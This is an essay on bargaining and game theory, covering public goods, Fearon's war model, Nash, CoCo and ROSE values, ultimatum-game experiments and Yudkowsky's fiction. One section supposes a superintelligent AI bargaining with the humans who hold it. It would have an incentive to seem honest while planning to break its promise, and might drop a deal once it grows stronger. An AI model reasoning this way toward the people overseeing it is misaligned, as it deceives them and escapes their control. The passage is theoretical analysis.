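The gains from these trades are limited if people's values are linear in resources, so that twice as much is always twice as good. Suppose a person who values pleasure and a person who values freedom each control a galaxy. They might design a society that is almost ideal by both standards and build it in both galaxies. Each would then get nearly twice as much value as before, but trade between the two could never more than double it. Multiplying everyone's value by nearly 100 would take 100 traders and a design that was nearly ideal by 100 different standards.

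*Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a way to gain much more. In its example, a million people each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which only they value, or with "consensium", something everybody values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of self-simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium, so without an agreement everyone makes self-simulations. If they all agree to make consensium instead, each person gets a million galaxies of it, which is 1,000 times better for them than one galaxy of self-simulations.

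Consensium is a moral public good, meaning something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Reducing poverty in distant countries may be a present-day example. In a more detailed version, 10 billion people have 100 trillion dollars between them, and each has the utility function

*u* = √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

Here *x* is what the person spends on their own basic needs, *y* is what they spend on self-simulations, and *g* is what everybody together spends on consensium. Forethought compares three ways of controlling the money:

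| Who decides | Basic needs | Self-simulations | Consensium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

People acting separately each spend 400 dollars on basic needs and the rest on self-simulations, because beyond 400 dollars, another dollar of basic needs adds less utility than the 0.025 that a dollar of self-simulations adds. Nobody buys consensium, because a dollar of it adds only 5 × 10⁻¹² to the buyer's utility. But if everyone agrees to contribute equally, each dollar per person buys 10 billion dollars' worth of consensium, which adds 0.05 to each person's utility, twice what a dollar of self-simulations adds. With fewer than 5 billion people, a dollar contributed this way would add less than a dollar spent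 on self-simulations, so people would buy no consensium even if they could coordinate perfectly.

Everybody would like the others to pay. Forethought considers contracts that take effect only if enough people sign. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or confused person can block the deal. If 90% have to sign, people may hold back, hoping the contract will succeed without them. In one example, 1,000 people value consensium 1% as much as self-simulations and can each pledge a dollar. In the equilibrium Forethought calculates, each person signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract takes effect only about a third of the time.

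Larger populations don't always do better. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.001% as much as self-simulations, a successful contract would give each signatory benefits they value at $900 for every dollar they paid, but its chance of success is only 0.001%. People could also free-ride by changing their values to stop wanting consensium, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely while keeping governments that can tax people to pay for what they vote for.

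How far this advice applies depends on what people want. Forethought expects linear values to matter most in a very rich future, partly because people with diminishing returns would tend to sell risky, distant resources to people who don't mind the risk. But many people today seem to give away a roughly fixed fraction of their income, even when they learn that a charity is extremely effective. If everyone did this, coordination would make consensium cheaper without making anyone spend more on it. If people have diminishing returns, spreading wealth among many who can't coordinate may also reduce spending on shared goods, because it takes less wealth to satisfy one rich person's private wants than those of many people.

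People also need to share some values but not all, because they wouldn't need to trade if they agreed about everything, and there would be no consensium to buy if they agreed about nothing. They may agree on something bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether trade could produce a nearly ideal future when only some people are trying to bring one about. They think this is more plausible than everyone coming to accept the correct moral view, because a minority that cares about doing good could bargain with the rest. But they warn that threats to destroy what people value could cancel the gains or make things worse than if nobody had bargained.

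### The cost of fighting

Two agents that want the same indivisible hoard of gold and share no other goals may still have a reason to make a deal, because both lose something by fighting over it. In Tomasik's example, two evenly matched bull seals compete for a harem of 100 cows. They would do just as well on average by taking 50 each, and would avoid injury.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, turns this idea into a model of war. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and the winner would take everything. War would cost A an amount *c*_A and B an amount *c*_B. If both states care only about averages, a war is worth *p* − *c*_A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*_B to B. Both therefore prefer peace if A's share, *x*, satisfies

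*p* − *c*_A < *x* < *p* + *c*_B

Suppose the prize is worth 100, A has a 60% chance of winning, and war would cost A 10 and B 15. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting. B expects 40 − 15 = 25, so it would rather have peace as long as A takes less than 75. Any share for A between 50 and 75 is better than war for both. This bargaining range is 25 wide, which is exactly the total cost of the war they avoid. (Where in the range they settle is a separate problem.)

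In Fearon's example, both states expect to come out ahead by fighting, yet there are deals that both would prefer to war. He uses this to argue against the common view that rational states fight when both expect to gain more than they lose. If the states dislike risk, the range of deals they both prefer is wider. Similarly, most civil lawsuits settle out of court because a trial would cost both sides money.

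One reason wars still happen is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. If B believes its chance of winning is 70% rather than 40%, it expects 55 from war. A still wants at least 50, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. Fearon argues that two rational states with the same information would agree on the odds, so they could avoid this impasse by sharing what they know. But each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight, so neither can take the other's word.

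States may also be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose A accepts a share of 60 today, but its chance of winning a war will fall to 20% next year. B could then demand a new division, and A would do better to accept anything above 10 than to fight. If A expects this, and most of the prize's value lies in the future, it may prefer to fight now for 50. B would promise not to reopen the deal, but nobody can enforce that promise. On this account, B's growing strength leads to war only because B cannot commit to the deal. Powell (2006) similarly finds that large, rapid shifts in power can make bargaining fail.

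In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, Fearon attributes the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender in the Second World War largely to their belief that nobody could enforce a deal with Hitler. He also notes that this kind of explanation has trouble accounting for why long wars often end in negotiated settlements, since the two sides must at some point have found terms they could trust.

Finally, the prize may be indivisible. For example, only one prince can sit on the throne of Spain. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his three explanations, because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere. They could also draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently have done to allocate construction contracts. A lottery that gives A the throne 60% of the time is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, and neither has to fight a war. Powell also denies that indivisibility eliminates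 the bargaining range. The harder problem may be getting the loser to accept the result, which is again a commitment problem.

### Agents with little to bargain with

Agents that follow FDT cooperate with their twins and pay the driver who rescues them from the desert. Some people therefore hope that a powerful FDT agent would leave something for weaker agents. The usual example is a superintelligent AI that wants only to make paperclips but might spare humanity a few stars.

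Some of FDT's developers reject this hope. An FDT agent cooperates with its twin only because it gets more of what it wants by doing so. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, the agent would defect, because the rock's move doesn't depend on the agent's. Humans who had lost control of the AI and had nothing to offer it would be in much the same position as the rock. Sharing with them would not produce any more paperclips, so the AI would keep everything whether it followed CDT or FDT.

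Humans who still had the AI locked up could offer to release it in exchange for a promise to hand over half the universe. Suppose they release it only if they judge that it will keep the promise, and that their judgement is correct with probability *a*. An AI that would keep its promise gets half the universe with probability *a*, while one that would break it gets the whole universe with probability 1 − *a*. The AI does better by keeping its promise only if *a*/2 is greater than 1 − *a*, so *a* must be more than 2/3. If the humans are guessing, with *a* at 1/2, an AI that would break its promise gets half the universe on average, and one that would keep it gets a quarter.

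The driver in the desert could judge the passenger less accurately, because the passenger gave up so little to be rescued. A superintelligent AI would also be much harder to judge. It would have a strong incentive to be recognisably honest, but an even stronger incentive to seem honest while planning to cheat. Humans who understood its mind well enough to tell the difference could probably have built an AI that shared their values, so they would not need the deal.

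A smaller demand is easier to enforce. If the humans asked for 1% of the universe, they would need to judge correctly only about 50.3% of the time. Critics of the pessimistic argument add that keeping humans alive might take only a millionth or a trillionth of the AI's resources, so even slight concern for them could be enough to save them. The pessimists answer that even one star would make a lot of paperclips, and that the AI might be able to become nearly certain that its jailers never had any idea what it would do. An AI that spared humans because it cared about them slightly would be showing kindness, which doesn't follow from any decision theory. The critics may still be right that such an AI is likely, but their argument then depends on its values rather than its skill at cooperation.

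Even an agent that is sure to win a war would lose something by fighting it, so by Fearon's reasoning it should prefer some settlement, though that settlement may leave the weaker agent with very little. Suppose the strong agent is certain to win a prize worth 100 but would lose 1 in the fighting, while the weak agent would get none of the prize and lose 50. The strong agent will reject any share below 99, so the weak agent can get at most 1, and it would accept even nothing rather than fight. The most it can get depends only on what the strong agent would lose in a war, so its own larger losses don't improve its best possible deal.

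Optimists reply that humans might live very well on 0.01% of a vast future economy, but humans would first have to survive on their share of the present one. At Bangladesh's population density of about 1,300 people per square kilometre, 8 billion people would need roughly 4% of the world's land for living space, not counting any extra farmland. An AI trying to expand quickly might find that land more valuable early on than later.

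The weak side's position may also get worse over time. If the AI keeps growing stronger, it might lose 5 in a war today but only 0.01 in a war a few years from now, and it would then have little reason to keep an earlier deal. A declining state faces the same problem. Humans could try to deter betrayal by preparing to destroy whatever they were about to lose. But once they had lost, destroying it would gain them nothing, so this would be a threat, and an AI that followed FDT might ignore it.

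## How should the gains be divided, and can threats change the division?

A settlement that both sides prefer to war can still leave one of them with almost everything. In Fearon's model, the first state's share could fall anywhere between 50 and 75 out of 100. Theories of bargaining are meant to pick one division from such a range. They differ mainly on how much one side's ability to hurt the other should affect the choice.

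### Nash's solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known answer in 1950. Nash made a few general assumptions about what two rational bargainers would agree on, and showed that only one outcome satisfies them:

- No other available outcome is better for both.
- If the two bargainers' positions are interchangeable, they do equally well.
- Changing the unit or the zero of either one's utility makes no difference.
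- Removing options that they would not have chosen makes no difference.

Write *u* for what each side gets from a deal and *d* for what it gets without one. The outcome that meets all four conditions is the one that maximises

(*u*_Alice − *d*_Alice) × (*u*_Bob − *d*_Bob)

among the deals that leave neither side worse off. When Alice and Bob divide 10 dollars and care only about money, the product is largest at 5 dollars each. If a neighbour will pay Alice 2 dollars when the talks fail, it is largest when she gets 6 dollars, which is her 2 dollars plus half of the remaining 8. Fearon's two states would settle on 62.5 and 37.5.

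The solution doesn't require comparing Alice's utility with Bob's, but it favours whoever minds risk less. If Alice's utility is the square root of her dollars and Bob's equals his dollars, she gets only $3.33 of the $10. A hungry person who badly needs the first few dollars would lose out in the same way. The solution may predict how people haggle, but it is an odd standard of fairness.

The division can be extreme when one side has much more to lose from a war. In the earlier example, the strong agent was certain to win a war, and the weak agent could get at most 1 out of 100 in any deal. Nash's solution gives the weak agent nothing, because avoiding a loss of 50 in the war is already such a large gain for it.

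### Burning money

Nash's first theory takes the disagreement point as given, but a bargainer may be able to move it. Nash extended the theory to threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953). *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) describes his procedure, in which each player first declares what they will do if the talks fail. These declarations set the disagreement point, and the players then share the gains relative to it.

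Suppose Alice and Bob can make 10 together and nothing apart. Alice can also burn 1 of her own money to destroy 5 of Bob's. If she threatens to do this unless they reach a deal, the disagreement point moves from 0 for each to −1 for her and −5 for him. A deal now improves on that point by 16 in total, or 8 each, so Alice gets 7 without burning anything, and Bob gets 3.

When the players can pay each other, there is a simple formula for the result:

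Alice gets (*s* + *d*)/2 and Bob gets (*s* − *d*)/2

Here *s* is the largest total they can produce, and *d* is the lead Alice would have over Bob if each cared only about the gap between them. In the example, *s* is 10 and *d* is 4. If Alice had to burn 5 of her own to destroy 5 of Bob's, *d* would be 0 and the threat would gain her nothing. So in Nash's theory, a threat benefits the person making it exactly when she can truthfully say "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". Schelling thought that comparison irrelevant to whether a threat works.

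If Bob gets the same ability to burn, the threats cancel out and they get 5 each again. But if acquiring the ability costs each of them 1.5, Alice gains by acquiring it alone, because 7 − 1.5 is more than 5. Bob then gains by copying her, because 5 − 1.5 is more than 3. They end up with 3.5 each.

Nash also assumes that declared threats are binding. Once talks fail, Alice would rather keep her 1 than carry out her threat, so Bob might not believe her. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) offer a firmer foundation for Nash's solution and extend it to repeated games with contracts. They argue that enforcing threats is a much smaller problem in these games than in Nash's one-off game.

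### The CoCo and Shapley values

Kohlberg and Neyman credit the formula to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Adam and Ehud Kalai later discovered it independently and called the result the CoCo value, because it combines a cooperative part (*s*) with a competitive part (*d*). It can reveal threats that are hard to see. In this game from Kohlberg and Neyman, the first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's:

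| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes up | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Alice goes down | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

By going up, Alice finishes 1 ahead of Bob whatever he does, even though the game looks symmetrical and each player can guarantee an average of 0 without the other's help. With *s* = 3 and *d* = 1, she gets 2 and he gets 1.

Shapley is better known for a different rule, the Shapley value. It gives each player the average amount they add when they join the group, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. In the burning example, Alice can secure 0 alone, while Bob can be sure only of −5, because she might burn his money. If she joins first, she adds 0 and he adds 10. If he joins first, he adds −5 and she adds 15. On average, she gets 7.5 and he gets 2.5.

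Alice gets more here than under the CoCo value because the calculation leaves out the 1 she would lose by burning. Kohlberg and Neyman consider this version unsuitable for analysing threats for that reason. In one of their examples, the players get 3 each, but one of them can spoil the outcome, losing 3 and making the other lose 2. The Shapley value gives that player 4 of the total 6, while the CoCo value gives each player 3.

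They also extend the CoCo value to larger groups. Suppose a regulator must approve the work of a large number of people who each produce the same amount. If the regulator approves the work, a group containing the regulator and a fraction *t* of these people finishes ahead of everyone else by *t* − (1 − *t*), or 2*t* − 1, of the total output. When this is negative, the regulator does better by blocking everything, which leaves the two sides level. The value of the regulator's position is the average of the better result as *t* runs from 0 to 1, which is 25% of everything the others produce.

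Two regulators' positions are together worth 42% if both must approve, but only 8.5% if approval from either one is enough. Punishment also lowers a single regulator's share, from 25% to 6.25% when the expected penalty for blocking without good reason is half of the lost output. Kohlberg and Neyman treat these numbers as a measure of the temptation to demand bribes. They predict what threats can gain and do not recommend that anyone pay.

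### Taking away the reward for threats

Diffractor (2022), in the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, points out that adopting the CoCo value as a rule encourages agents to invent new ways of hurting each other. If Alice finds something she can do that doesn't matter to her but that Bob would pay 1,000 dollars to avoid, her share goes up by 500 dollars.

Kalai and Kalai derived the CoCo value from five assumptions, so anyone who rejects the result has to reject at least one of them. Diffractor rejects the assumption that having more options never makes a player worse off. In Chicken, a driver whose car has no steering wheel gets her way, because any sensible opponent swerves. Installing a wheel can leave her worse off, because the opponent will then expect her to swerve some of the time. Similarly, Bob might pay a lot to avoid a harm that Alice is unable to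 prevent, but it doesn't follow that he should pay as much when she could choose not to harm him.

One possible fix is to require the disagreement point to be an equilibrium, so that each side's fallback is its best response to the other's. Burning money is never Alice's best response, so she and Bob would again get 5 each. But many games have several equilibria. In Chicken, for example, the drivers would have to bargain over which one to use as their fallback. A commenter on the post also objects that an agent who chooses whole policies might adopt a policy of driving straight on, in which case the harsher fallback would actually happen.

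Diffractor's later proposal, also from 2022, is the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". It is easiest to see when only one side can act and the other can only pay. Suppose Bob can run his workshop at night or by day. At night he earns 40, but his neighbour Alice loses sleep worth 100 to her. By day he earns 30 and she loses nothing. Under the ROSE value, Bob works by day and Alice pays him 10, which brings him up to the 40 he would have earned at night. She keeps the rest of the gain. Under the CoCo value, she would pay him 55.

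If Bob also had a siren that would leave Alice another $200 worse off and that he wouldn't enjoy using, the CoCo value would raise her payment to $155, while the ROSE value would leave it at $10. If he enjoyed using the siren as much as gaining $1, she would pay him $11 under the ROSE value.

When both sides can act, the calculation has three steps:

1. A coin toss decides who moves first.
2. The first mover chooses an action, expecting the other to respond selfishly, and pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead.
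3. The second mover guarantees the first mover the amount this would have earned, proposes whatever joint plan has the largest total of all, and keeps the remainder.

A player's ROSE value is their average payoff over the two results of the coin toss. In the burning example, suppose the joint project pays 5 to each unless they agree otherwise. If Alice moves first, she can burn Bob's money and leave him with 5 less, but the total would also fall by 6. She has no reason to do it, so they get 5 each.

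The ROSE value also treats the weak agent from the war example a little better than Nash's solution does. The most the strong agent could take is 100 and the least it would accept is 99, so they settle halfway, with 99.5 for the strong agent and 0.5 for the weak one. They would settle there even if the weak agent stood to lose 5,000 in a war instead of 50. The disagreement point limits what each side can demand, and making it worse for the other side has no effect apart from changing those limits.

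This protection covers only harms that are equally bad for the target whatever it does, and many threats are conditional. Suppose Alice can announce that she will burn Bob's 5 unless he hands it over. When she moves first, he ends up with nothing either way, so she gets all 10. When he moves first, they get 5 each. Her average is 7.5, more than the 7 she gets from the CoCo value. But the ROSE value bases her reward on what she can take, not on the damage she can do. If she could destroy 500 of Bob's instead of 5, but he still had only 5 to hand over, the ROSE value would still give her 7.5, while the CoCo value would give her 254.5.

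It can also be harsh on people who have already done their part. Suppose a baker has a fresh loaf that he will throw away unless Alice buys it. If she can only pay and he can only hand over the bread or bin it, she owes him about a cent. Before he bakes the loaf, he needs to get her to agree to cover his costs.

The ROSE value also has technical drawbacks. With three or more players, it can't treat each coalition as one player, because doing so sometimes gives a person less than they could get alone. When the players can't pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, so they can still disagree about which one to use. Diffractor proved that, when one side can only pay, the ROSE value is the only one that meets a short list of conditions, but said the general version might not be the right solution.

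### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Two agents who both want a fair division may disagree about what is fair. Suppose Alice offers Bob 4 of 10 dollars, and Bob thinks 5 each is fair. Always accepting such offers would give her a reason to offer less, but always refusing would leave him with nothing, even when she made an honest mistake. The novel *planecrash* proposes that he accept as often as he can without letting her profit from the low offer.

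If Bob accepts an offer of *x* with probability *p*, Alice gets (10 − *x*) × *p* on average. A fair offer would have given her 5. He therefore wants

*p* < 5/(10 − *x*)

For an offer of 4, this means accepting with a probability just under 5/6. The novel's children divide 12 sweets this way. They accept an offer of 5 with a probability slightly below 6/7, and an offer of 4 with a probability a little further below 6/8, so a greedier proposer does slightly worse.

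The table shows the results for Bob's rule, ignoring these small reductions.

| Alice offers | Bob accepts | Alice's average | Bob's average | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 | $0 |
| $4.50 | 91% | $5 | $4.09 | $0.91 |
| $4 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $3 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $2 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $1 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Other rules would also discourage low offers. If Bob accepted with a probability equal to the share he was offered, Alice would do best by offering half, but he would then reject half of all fair offers. Under the *planecrash* rule, Bob accepts as often as he can without letting Alice gain from making a low offer.

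It also works for threats. Consider a version of Chicken in which a driver who swerves alone gets −1, the other driver gets 5, and a crash costs each of them 100. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which is worth 2 to each on average. If Bob instead commits himself to driving straight on, Alice can swerve with probability *p* such that

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*) < 2

so *p* must be below about 97.1%. If she swerves 97% of the time, Bob gets 1.85 on average and would have done better to toss the coin. Alice gets −3.97, which is unpleasant but far better than the −100 she would get by never giving way. In the milder version of Chicken described earlier, where a crash is worth 0 and the fair result is 3 each, she can swerve only 75% of the time. A less frightening crash has to happen more often to deter anyone.

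The target in the mechanical blackmail case can use the same rule. He pays with a probability just under 1,000/1,001, the probability at which the blackmailer would break even on average. If she sends a letter anyway, he loses about 1,998 dollars on average, about twice the demand but far less than the 1,000,000 he would lose by always refusing.

If the blackmailer would lose nothing by exposing her target, he would have to refuse every time to deter her, because she would profit from any chance of being paid. A target who knows nothing about what the threatener would lose by carrying out the threat is in a similar position, because he can't tell what probability of paying would be low enough to make the threat unprofitable.

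### When two agents disagree about what is fair

The last column of the table also shows what Alice and Bob lose if she sincerely believes she deserves more than half. If she thinks she deserves 6 dollars, they lose 1.67 dollars on average. If both refused anything less than what they considered fair, they would lose all 10 dollars.

The loss also depends on who makes the offer. If Bob proposes an even split, Alice thinks he is taking 5 dollars when he deserves 4. By her version of the rule, she accepts 4/5 of the time. Each then gets 4 dollars on average, and together they lose an average of 2.

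If Alice only wanted money, she would offer 5 dollars as soon as she learned Bob's rule, and nothing would be lost. But always deferring to other people's ideas of fairness would reward them for claiming more. Agents who refuse to defer for this reason may commit to incompatible shares. Bob's rule keeps the losses small only if the two claims are fairly close. If Alice and Bob each believe they deserve 9 dollars, Bob accepts her offer of 1 dollar only one time in nine, and together they lose 8.89 dollars on average.

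Another difficulty is that Alice may be able to make a new offer if Bob refuses. If he judges each offer separately, she can offer 1 dollar, then 2, and so on up to 5 until he accepts. They always reach a deal, and she averages 8.33 dollars while he averages 1.67. Insisting that any second offer be fair doesn't help Bob much, because Alice can still open with 1 dollar and fall back on 5, which gives her 7.22 on average.

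To remove her advantage, Bob has to consider the whole sequence. If he accepts an opening offer of 1 dollar with probability *p* and a later offer of 5 with probability *q*, he needs

9*p* + 5*q*(1 − *p*) < 5

At *p* = 5/9, he must refuse every later offer, including fair ones. If he always rejects the opening offer, he can safely accept almost every fair offer that follows. So when further offers are likely, it seems better to reject low opening offers and explain why. But bargainers can't always tell a trick from an honest change of mind. Alice might raise her offer because her neighbour's alternative fell through, and a strict rule against reopening talks would then rule out a good deal.

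Bob also has to know what the money is worth to Alice. If her utility grows with the square of her dollars, keeping 6 dollars with probability 5/6 is worth 30 to her, while 5 dollars for certain is worth 25, so she would keep making low offers. Alice also has to know Bob's rule. She can't learn it from one refusal, because a refusal decided by a die roll looks the same as one made in anger. A public record of his past decisions would help.

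Unequal effort makes it harder to say what a fair offer is. In *planecrash*, two children work on a puzzle that pays 12 sweets, and one of them may have to work harder. They each report their effort and divide the sweets in proportion. If Alice's effort is equivalent to 3 sweets and Bob's to 1, she gets 9 and he gets 3. Under the Shapley value, they would first take sweets equal to their effort and then divide the remaining 8 equally, so she would get 7 and he would get 5. Both methods reward exaggerating one's effort. In Golarion, where people lie more, they ignore effort and take half each.

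An even split does not protect a silk merchant who meets a series of highwaymen, each able to burn whatever silk he is carrying. If he gives each of them half, he has about 3% left after five meetings. He could say that a highwayman's fair share is nothing, because the silk would have arrived safely if the highwayman had not been there. But if the highwayman loses nothing by burning the silk, the merchant must then never hand over any silk under the acceptance rule, and he may lose it all.

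The merchant's problem comes from the choice of baseline, and the theories of division don't agree on one. In the burning example, Alice's fair share is 5 if we disregard her threat, 7 by the CoCo value, and 7.5 by the Shapley value. She could bargain by any of these standards without contradicting herself, so Bob can't choose between them on consistency alone. The acceptance rule takes an idea of fairness as an input and limits what the parties lose by disagreeing about it. It also leaves open whether Bob should change his idea after many failed deals. If he does, stubborn proposers can gradually get him to accept less, but if he doesn't, he may keep losing money over an honest difference of opinion.

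### What people reject

Experiments on the ultimatum game show what people treat as fair. *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis of 96 results from 29 countries, summarizes the literature as showing that proposers offer 40% on average and most responders reject offers of 20% or less. An earlier meta-analysis of 75 results, *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (2004), also found an average offer of 40%. Responders rejected 16% of offers, and rejected fewer when the share offered or the total was larger.

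Rejection rates for individual offers allow a comparison with the *planecrash* rule. In *The role of social status and testosterone in human conspicuous consumption*, people who had just won or lost a competition accepted or rejected offers of a share of 10 pounds. The last two columns of the table show what a proposer would earn on average against such responders.

| Offer | Rejected under the rule | Rejected by losers | Rejected by winners | Proposer's average against losers | Proposer's average against winners |
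|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 44% | 64% | 74% | £3.25 | £2.36 |
| £2 | 38% | 47% | 67% | £4.25 | £2.63 |
| £3 | 29% | 27% | 39% | £5.12 | £4.24 |
| £4 | 17% | 10% | 11% | £5.41 | £5.33 |
| £5 | 0% | 1% | 1% | £4.94 | £4.94 |

Both groups rejected very low offers more often than the rule requires, and offers of 4 pounds less often. A selfish proposer who knew these rejection rates would offer 4 pounds, which happens to match the average offer in the meta-analyses. Responders do notice the difference between 4 and 5. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) found in a large set of classroom experiments that people accept equal splits more often and more quickly than slightly unequal ones.

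People seem to reject unfair offers largely because rejection costs the proposer money. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compares the ultimatum game with an "impunity game", in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer. Participants rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game. If they had mainly wanted to express anger, the two rates should have been closer. They may have wanted only to punish the proposer or reduce inequality, so the result doesn't show that they were following a policy to discourage low offers.

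Proposers offer as much as they do partly because they fear rejection. In a "dictator game", where the other person can't refuse, people usually offer less than in the ultimatum game. The meta-analysis of 29 countries found that this gap depends on economic development, and in the least developed countries it could not rule out that people offer the same in both games.

Other experiments suggest that the split people consider fair depends on the circumstances. In *Fairness overrides reputation*, responders saw a proposer choose to keep 8 and offer 2 over one alternative split. They rejected this offer most often when the alternative was an even split, and less often when the alternative was for the proposer to keep all 10 or when the proposer had no real choice. In *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making*, participants rejected unfair offers more often when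 they expected the group they were playing with to be generous.

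## When may an agent deny or destroy what another agent values?

Denial means preventing another agent from getting what it values because one dislikes the result itself, rather than to change its behaviour. A woman who drags a torturer away from his victim would do so even if he could never learn from the experience, so her act of denial passes the response test. An agent may object so strongly to what another wants that it would rather prevent it than take a share of the proceeds, whereas responders who reject a low offer in the ultimatum game would have accepted a better one.

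One reader of Yudkowsky's fiction proposes a rule that they think explains when his characters may harm each other. Under this rule, agents should not threaten others whose values are compatible with their own, because they can trade instead. Where no trade could benefit both sides, an agent trying to stop another may spend up to the amount it would lose if the other succeeded. An advantage of the rule is that it requires no agreement about ethics. Another reader considered a moral test, under which a robber who says he will blow up a bank is making a threat, while a bank that would blow itself up rather than be robbed is deterring robbers. That reader rejected the test because decision theory is supposed to work for agents with any values.

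### The price of stopping someone

Suppose Bob wants to dam a river that runs past Alice's house. The dam would be worth $9,000 to him and would cost her $6,000. She can stop it with a lawsuit that costs her $2,000 and is certain to succeed. Without a deal she sues, because losing $2,000 is better than losing $6,000, and Bob gets nothing. But if he pays her $5,000 to let him build, she loses only $1,000 overall and he gains $4,000. Any payment between $4,000 and $9,000 is better for both than the lawsuit.

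More generally, say that the dam would cost Alice *L* and be worth *g* to Bob, and that stopping it would cost her *c*. She will stop him if *c* is less than *L*. She needs at least *L* − *c* to let him build, and he will pay at most *g*, so he can't buy her consent when

*g* < *L* − *c*

If the dam were worth only 3 to Bob, for example, he would not pay the 4 she needs.

Even then, they don't have to go to court. Bob knows he will lose, so he would give up the dam for any small payment, and Alice would pay up to 2 to avoid the lawsuit. The table shows the possible deals when the dam would cost Alice 6.

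| Bob's gain | Cost of stopping him | Without a deal | Deals that both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | Alice stops him | He builds and pays her 4 to 9, or gives up and receives up to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | Alice stops him | He gives up and receives up to 2 |
| 3 | 8 | Bob builds | He gives up and receives 3 to 6 |
| 9 | 8 | Bob builds | None |

The proposal permits denial only when no trade could benefit both sides. When stopping someone takes resources, such a trade almost always exists unless the two sides' values are completely opposed. If they were, Bob would enjoy Alice's legal bill as much as she minded it, so he would not give up the dam for less than 2, which is the most she would pay. Threats would also be impossible, because under the textbook definition a threatened act must be worse for both sides. Taken literally, the proposal therefore forbids every possible threat and permits denial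 only in a case that hardly ever arises.

A looser version is more useful, because trades often fail even when both sides could gain. Bob may have nothing Alice wants, or they may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Alice may also worry that if she pays Bob to give up his dam, her other neighbours will start planning dams they don't want. Denial seems reasonable in these cases, at least if Alice has looked for a deal first.

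The proposal's spending limit also makes sense, because an agent that says it will spend more than its own loss is making a threat. If the lawsuit cost 8, suing would be worse for Alice than putting up with the dam, so her only reason to sue would be to influence Bob or somebody else.

### Three species

Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a harder test, because its three species have a lot in common. A human ship meets the Babyeaters, crystalline aliens who have about a hundred children each and eat nearly all of them. The children can think and talk, and they protest as the adults catch them. They take about a month to be digested, probably in great pain. The custom began as a way to avoid starvation. The Babyeaters could now have fewer children instead, but they regard sacrificing their children as the essence of goodness.

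Some of the crew want to destroy the alien ship and send an army to rescue the children. Their commander, Akon, refuses to fire on a ship that has not fired on him. The ship's Confessor, whose job is to keep the crew sane, points out that nobody has said what would happen after an invasion. The humans could exterminate the Babyeaters, imprison them forever, or alter them to have one child at a time. The ship's expert on aliens thinks the altered Babyeaters would hate themselves for being unable to eat babies.

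A third ship then arrives, belonging to the Superhappies, who are far more advanced than humans, have abolished pain among themselves and feel other people's suffering as their own. They object to human life for much the same reason that humans object to the Babyeaters' way of life. Human adults may have theories about why pain is valuable, but a child with a broken finger only wants the pain to stop. If agents may prevent whatever they find intolerable, then humans may rescue the Babyeater children, but the Superhappies may also remake humanity.

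The Superhappies propose that all three species change:

- The Babyeaters will eat their children only before the children become conscious.
- Humans and Babyeaters will give up bodily pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles.
- The Superhappies will learn to enjoy more complicated pleasures, make art that humans like and acquire a sense of humour.
- Humans and Superhappies will have extra infants and eat most of them before they become conscious, to compensate the Babyeaters.

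Akon notices that this offer is more generous than what his crew had planned for the Babyeaters, whom they had not thought of compensating. But the Superhappies will impose the changes on the Babyeaters by force if necessary, and the crew doesn't believe humans can refuse either. One reader of the story objected that a fair proposer would have kept improving the offer until the Babyeaters accepted it. Another, commenting on the chapter *Three Worlds Decide*, thought it absurd to pay people in art and jokes for giving up their identity.

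In the first of two endings, Akon accepts. After their talks with the Babyeaters fail, the Superhappies destroy the Babyeater ship and go to transform the rest of that species. They come to Earth a few weeks later. By then a quarter of Akon's crew have killed themselves, and on Earth many parents have killed their children and themselves. The Superhappies have kept their side of the bargain, and their once hideous ships now look beautiful to humans. Akon pinches himself hard one last time and lives happily from then on.

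In the second ending, the Confessor stuns Akon, who would have kept his word, and takes command. The crew has just discovered that an ordinary ship's engine can make a star explode, which also destroys the "starlines" that ships use to travel to and from it. They return to Huygens, the human colony connected to the nova, and blow up its star, which closes the Superhappies' route to the rest of humanity. There isn't time to evacuate even a tenth of the planet's children, and the explosion kills about 15 billion people, including the crew.

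The crew could have blown up a star at the nova instead, which would have killed only themselves. But that would have kept the Superhappies from reaching the Babyeaters, whose children would have kept dying. Yudkowsky had told readers that the second ending would be the true one only if one of them suggested it in time. In the comments on *Three Worlds Decide*, one reader explains that destroying Huygens would protect humanity and still let the Superhappies deal with the Babyeaters.

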